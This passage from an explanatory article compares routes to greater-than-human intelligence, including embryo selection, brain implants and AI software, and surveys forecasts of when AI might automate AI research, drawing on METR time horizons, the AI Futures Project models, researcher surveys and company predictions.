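Choosing the best of a hundred embryos instead of the best of ten adds only about seven IQ points, even with the better score. Larger gains would require repeated selection. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm, combine them, and select again. Each generation would take months instead of decades. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten could add as many as 65 points, with diminishing returns.

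Actual screening is much weaker. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos with the genetic scores then available would add about 2.5 IQ points. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was offering couples tests on up to 100 embryos for $50,000 and promising a gain of more than six points. Other companies have since begun selling intelligence predictions. But most couples have only a handful of viable embryos, and nobody can yet check the predictions against the adults those embryos become. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics judged in 2024 that embryo screening based on genetic scores wasn't ready for clinical use.

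Repeated selection is further off. Scientists have raised mice from eggs grown from ordinary cells, but they can't yet do this safely in humans. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs using DNA from skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

Even with a perfect method, the enhanced children would have to grow up. A child conceived in 2027 could finish a doctorate around 2055. By then, an AI company that trained a new leading model every four months would have trained more than 80.

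### Brain implants

Implants avoid this delay because adults can use them, but so far they mostly restore lost abilities. Neuralink put its first implant in a paralysed man in January 2024, and he learned to move a computer cursor at about 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for the company's engineers using a mouse. In 2023, a woman who could no longer speak clearly used implants at Stanford to produce 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of normal conversation.

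A faster connection might not make a healthy person much cleverer. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, even in demanding activities such as typing or competitive gaming, although their senses take in around a billion. If they are right, people are limited by how fast they think rather than how fast they can move their fingers, which supports Bostrom's doubts about implants. An implant would have to do part of the thinking itself to get around this limit. Most of the extra intelligence would then come from the AI it connects to, which a researcher can already use through a screen.

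### Helping AI research or overtaking it?

Modest enhancement could still matter to AI research, because a small change in a group's average has a large effect at the extremes. If average IQ rises by 5 points, the share of people scoring above 145 nearly triples, from 1.35 to 3.8 per thousand. About 95,000 American babies a year are conceived through IVF. Giving all of them 5 extra points would produce about 240 more people above 145 each year. That would help science, and Davidson's survey of AI researchers suggests that talent matters a lot in their field.

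People with enhanced minds would probably join AI companies long before they could surpass what those companies build. Nobody can copy an enhanced researcher or run her at a hundred times normal speed. Any improvements she made to embryo selection would benefit only the next generation, while improvements to AI would produce results within months.

| Route | What is still missing | Time for one round of improvement | Money and people |
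|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Reliable research judgement and long independent projects | About 3 to 4 months for a leading model | A large part of up to $828 billion in planned infrastructure spending in 2026 |
| Brain-inspired algorithm | An idea that nobody has found | Possibly days or weeks once it exists | Small groups, plus some work inside AI companies |
| Whole-brain emulation | A human map, its chemistry and a tested model | Years for each large map | Fewer than 500 people working directly on it |
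| Embryo selection | Better scores, more embryos and grown-up children | 25 years or more | Fertility clinics and start-ups |
| Brain implants | Any clear gain for healthy people | Years, including clinical trials | Hundreds of millions of dollars at the largest companies |

Of these alternatives, only a brain-inspired algorithm could plausibly arrive without much warning, because finding it might take one good idea and little money. Emulation depends on a long series of visible steps. The Human Brain Project spent about €100 million a year, while the big technology companies now spend several thousand times as much on infrastructure. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) describes deep anxiety among neuroscientists about funding cuts in the United States.

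AI also helps the slower routes, most clearly by tracing neurons that people once had to trace by hand. Human brain emulation is therefore more likely to follow a software takeoff than to precede one. The order could change if governments held AI research back for several decades. Genetically selected children would have time to grow up, and neuroscientists might finish mapping a human brain. Genetic selection and brain mapping could both continue under an agreement that restricted only conventional AI training.

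## When do forecasters expect a takeoff, and how fast do they think it would go?

AI software is much closer to a takeoff than the other routes are, so nearly all recent forecasts are about when AI will take over AI research and how quickly AI will improve after that.

Forecasters stop the clock at different points. The AI Futures Project uses four milestones:

- An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
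- A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Expert-beating AI, which the project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at those tasks.

### Counting the brain's operations

The oldest method is to estimate how many operations a brain performs each second and predict when computers will match it. In 1988 Hans Moravec put the figure at $10^{13}$ and predicted human-level AI by 2010. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), computers reached his projected speed in 2008, but no human-level AI followed.

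The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a figure of $10^{16}$ operations a second in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020, AI to reach human level in 2029, and a "singularity" to follow in 2045. A graphics card that cost under $1,000 in 2020 managed about $10^{14}$ operations a second, a hundredth of what he had predicted. Yet 2029 now looks like a reasonable guess for human-level AI, partly because companies train AI on billions of dollars' worth of chips rather than on a home computer. Moravec, by contrast, was right about the hardware but wrong about the AI.

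In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system. Her lowest estimate was the amount a person's brain uses while learning, $10^{24}$ operations, a figure Forethought also uses. Her highest, about $10^{41}$, covered all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. She assigned probabilities to these and several estimates in between, then worked out when somebody could afford each one. This gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100 of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

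Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with predicting the AI boom, and finds that its assumptions have mostly held up better than its critics' did. But it no longer considers a date in the 2050s plausible, partly because algorithms appear to have improved faster than Cotra assumed. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, a reduction by a factor of about 5 over six years. The threefold yearly improvement that Epoch AI estimated would cut it by a factor of about 700 over the same period. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

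Brain comparisons don't show how fast AI would progress after reaching human level. Kurzweil, however, predicted that the singularity would come sixteen years after human-level AI, which falls between Bostrom's moderate and slow takeoffs.

### Longer and longer tasks

METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can finish. It times human experts on a set of software tasks, tests the model on the same tasks, and finds the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

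In March 2025 METR estimated that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but recent growth has been faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 131 days for the period since 2023, down from 165 in the earlier version. At 131 days, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year. Some of the drop from 165 to 131 days probably reflects changes in the tests rather than in the models, because METR had added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

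The tests are also becoming too easy for the newest models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), and even the revised set has few that these models fail. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. Her forecast already seemed too cautious, but the new estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

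The uncertainty matters a great deal when someone extends the line. This table shows when the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, starting from February 2026:

| Time horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 197 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | early 2029 | late 2030 |
| 12 hours | late 2028 | early 2030 |
| 66 hours | late 2027 | late 2028 |

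The slower rate is METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. It could be the better guide if growth slows in 2026 or 2027, as *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, predicts. Companies have been increasing the share of their computing that goes to reinforcement learning from a small base, and they can't keep doing so for long once that share is large.

Nobody knows what time horizon would let AI replace a research staff, though. A model that fails half of its year-long projects might be very useful or might need constant supervision. The tasks used to measure the horizon are also all software tasks with clear scoring.

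### Cotra's extrapolation

Building on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, Cotra argued in November 2026 that each better model would speed up the company's researchers further. If that acceleration compounds, she wrote, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

How much progress a year could hold depends on how quickly the pace itself grows. Suppose a company starts the year at twice its old pace:

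| Growth in the pace over the next year | Progress made, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Doubles once | 2.9 |
| Doubles twice | 4.3 |
| Doubles four times | 10.8 |

Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled in the year or so before METR's assessment, and another doubling would yield about three years' worth of progress at the old pace. So superintelligence would arrive by late 2027 only if it was already no more than about three years away at that pace, or if the compounding sped up.

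Cotra made the extrapolation conditional on compounding and did not offer it as a settled forecast. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, thinks she used the word "naively" to acknowledge that the picture is too simple, even though he wants companies to stop almost immediately.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts METR's findings, which he had at first largely endorsed. He points out that METR did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute as a cause of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. A model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that if Anthropic's experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

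He also thinks the reported gains in labour are too high to believe. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply researchers are only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Multiplying the overall figure by the 1.24 from experiment compute gives roughly 1.4, which is well short of a doubling but within the range that METR said would not surprise it.

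This is the best answer so far to the staff polls, but OpenAI's question understates the total benefit of AI. GPT-5.2 was already a useful research tool, so the responses measure the gain over that model rather than over having no AI. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher than the survey implies.

If METR is right about the doubling, the finding is stronger evidence about when a takeoff would start than about how fast it would then go. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes it as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. Better models have evidently added a lot of research labour, but it is less clear whether labour can keep raising progress without more chips. A twofold speed-up is evidence against the most severe compute bottlenecks that economists have proposed, though chips could still run short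 at a fivefold or tenfold speed-up.

### AI 2027 and the models that followed

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its research. In the scenario, full automation of coding, superhuman AI research and superintelligence arrive within months of each other in 2027.

The *AI 2027* scenario was faster than its writers' median forecasts. By the time it was published, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, and other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is only about a one-in-five chance of a faster one.

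In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting method with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates AI research as it becomes automated. The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier models had, in large part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

At first the model used METR's time horizon to estimate when AI could do all of a company's coding. Its builders thought the horizon would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in about three and a half years, so AI would reach the milestone by then whatever length of task it requires. Critics replied that a steeper curve might only reflect how the test behaves at high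 scores, and not that ability is arriving sooner. The project answered that an AI's ability to complete extremely long tasks is direct evidence that it is an automated coder, whatever the shape of the curve up to that point.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's August revision, conceded much of the criticism. It calls the method's weaknesses huge and adds two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The second gets the most weight. In its simplest form it assumes that the speed-up, minus one, grows exponentially. The time until an automated coder is then

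$$t = T\,\log_2\frac{U_{\text{AC}}-1}{U_0-1}$$

where $U_0$ is today's coding speed-up, $U_{\text{AC}}$ is the speed-up an automated coder would give, and $T$ is the time in which the excess over one doubles. Kokotajlo's median values were 2, 20 and five months, which give about 21 months, or May 2028. The next table keeps 20 as the target and varies the other two inputs:

| Coding speed-up in August 2026 | Excess doubles every 3.5 months | Excess doubles every 5 months |
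|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | early 2029 | spring 2030 |
| 2 times | late 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 4 times | spring 2027 | autumn 2027 |

The speed-up of 1.04 is close to Kokotajlo's lower bound, which is based on a METR study, and the speed-up of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey. The disagreement over self-reports therefore changes the date by more than two years.

The August revision also slowed the forecast takeoff. In the earlier simulation, a better algorithm took effect immediately, but a company must first train a new model with it. Including this training time makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, added a 25% chance that unknown delays would stretch the step from automated coder to expert-beating AI to at least six months. He also thought automating chip research would make a step of more than five years quite unlikely. All the project's forecasts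 assume that nobody slows the work on purpose.

METR's assessment then surprised the modellers. They interpreted it as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, and even their most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, tried several methods for dating the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
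|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has taken over | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The full simulation, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

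All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and their estimates of the chance that AI will outperform experts before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The full simulation gives an earlier date partly because it includes the effect of automation speeding up progress along the way. When the modellers also required it to match a smaller acceleration of 1.2 in May, it predicted slower progress.

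Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Tadepalli objects more to the next step. The AI Futures model treats AI that outperforms human experts as a further milestone of AI research, so faster research brings it sooner. Sceptics think that AI would need data from other fields to outperform experts there, and that only experience in those fields can supply it. METR's evidence comes from inside an AI company, so it has no bearing on this objection.

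ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimated how much the objection could matter by splitting research judgement in two. One part is knowing which small experiments will work at full scale, which AI can practise because the results come back quickly. The other is knowing whether a good test score reflects real value. The AI Futures model has research judgement improve by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace, enough to lift a median researcher to about the best in 700. If both parts improve that fast, ronbodkin's model gives expert-beating AI in June 2027. If the hard-to-check part improves by only half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029.

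That 20-month delay comes from one assumption, and no one has measured the right value for it. The delay would leave time for several more generations of models, and for governments or companies to react.

### Asking researchers and forecasters

The largest survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and her colleagues, drew 2,778 responses in late 2023. The combined forecast gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, down from 2060 in the previous year's survey. Asked when machines could take over every occupation, researchers didn't give an even chance until 2116. Changing the wording moved the date by 69 years, more than the 13-year shift between surveys, so neither forecast can be a precise guide.

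The researchers also judged an argument much like Good's, that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. A little over half thought this was at least about as likely as not. In the 2022 survey, the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of human-level AI, but a 60% chance within thirty years. Many researchers therefore accepted the feedback loop but expected it to take a while.

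METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, asked about speed more precisely. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute recruited eight people with experience in forecasting AI, most of whom had also done technical research, and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records on general questions. They estimated the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

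| Condition | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition changed the superforecasters' forecasts a lot but barely changed the experts'. Evidence that AI beat people at day-long research tasks would have changed few participants' minds, because many already expected that by 2027. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained very sceptical. The two groups also disagreed about the acceleration's effects on the world. The median superforecaster gave each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, less than a 0.5% chance, while the median expert gave each more than 18%.

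With 18 participants, the study can only suggest where people disagree, but its question is still relevant. Any qualifying period would have to start by about the end of 2026. Two years at twice the old pace would cover only four of the six years of progress required, so the doubled pace that METR later reported at Anthropic would have to increase soon to meet the condition.

### What the companies expect

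Company leaders give dates close to the AI Futures Project's, but for different things.

| Who | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | within two to three years of October 2026 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", which can do the kinds of thinking people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
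| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI", at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields | late 2026 or early 2027 |

Hassabis has set the most demanding standard. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that he has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. Legg's milestone requires only ordinary human ability, so both could be right even though Legg's date is earlier. Digg reported Legg's figure in November and described it as provisional. Legg's view has changed little since 2011, when his average estimate was 2028.

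OpenAI's date is a goal, the next one after its research intern, and it covers AI research rather than every kind of thinking.

Anthropic gave its prediction to the American government in March 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* set out what Anthropic would have to achieve first and judged that it was unlikely to do so in time. That judgement looks sound, because AI was still doing only limited work on training without human help when METR assessed Anthropic.

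These companies know more than outsiders about their unreleased models, but they also need investors' confidence. None of the four dates comes with a forecast of how fast progress would be afterwards.

### How independent are the forecasts?

Task lengths, programmers' speed-ups, the AI Futures simulations and most of the company statements suggest that AI will take over AI research between 2027 and about 2030. Much of this agreement comes from the same evidence, so it is weaker than it looks.

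METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted many of the forecasts from November 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. A week after the assessment appeared, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expected it by 2030, citing METR's finding and AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer. The AI Futures Project called the assessment its biggest reason for changing its forecast. Most of the methods behind the project's November forecast also depend on figures from inside Anthropic, so an error in the company's capabilities index or staff polls would affect several of them at once.

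The models are related too. A METR researcher's personal forecast of near-full research automation uses a simplified version of the AI Futures model, and ronbodkin's uses a modified one. Even Tadepalli's criticism uses Greenblatt's formula for how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster, and Greenblatt helped Cotra with her model.

The surveys are more independent, and they give later dates and lower chances of rapid acceleration. But researchers answered them before most of the progress of 2026, and the 2023 survey predates anything like today's coding agents.

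Earlier forecasters, such as Good, Moravec and Vinge's more optimistic readers, tended to expect AI too early. Since 2020, forecasts have more often underestimated the pace of progress, including Cotra's report, her January forecast of task lengths and, if METR is right, the AI Futures Project's August model.

*AI 2027* has been the main exception. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which would move its takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, they and their colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. In November, the same group calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario, but this comparison covers only one measure and relies on METR's estimate.

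Their dates have changed just as much. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland expected expert-beating AI in 2031. He moved that date to 2033 by that summer and to 2035 by January 2026. Ten months later, he and his colleagues put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.
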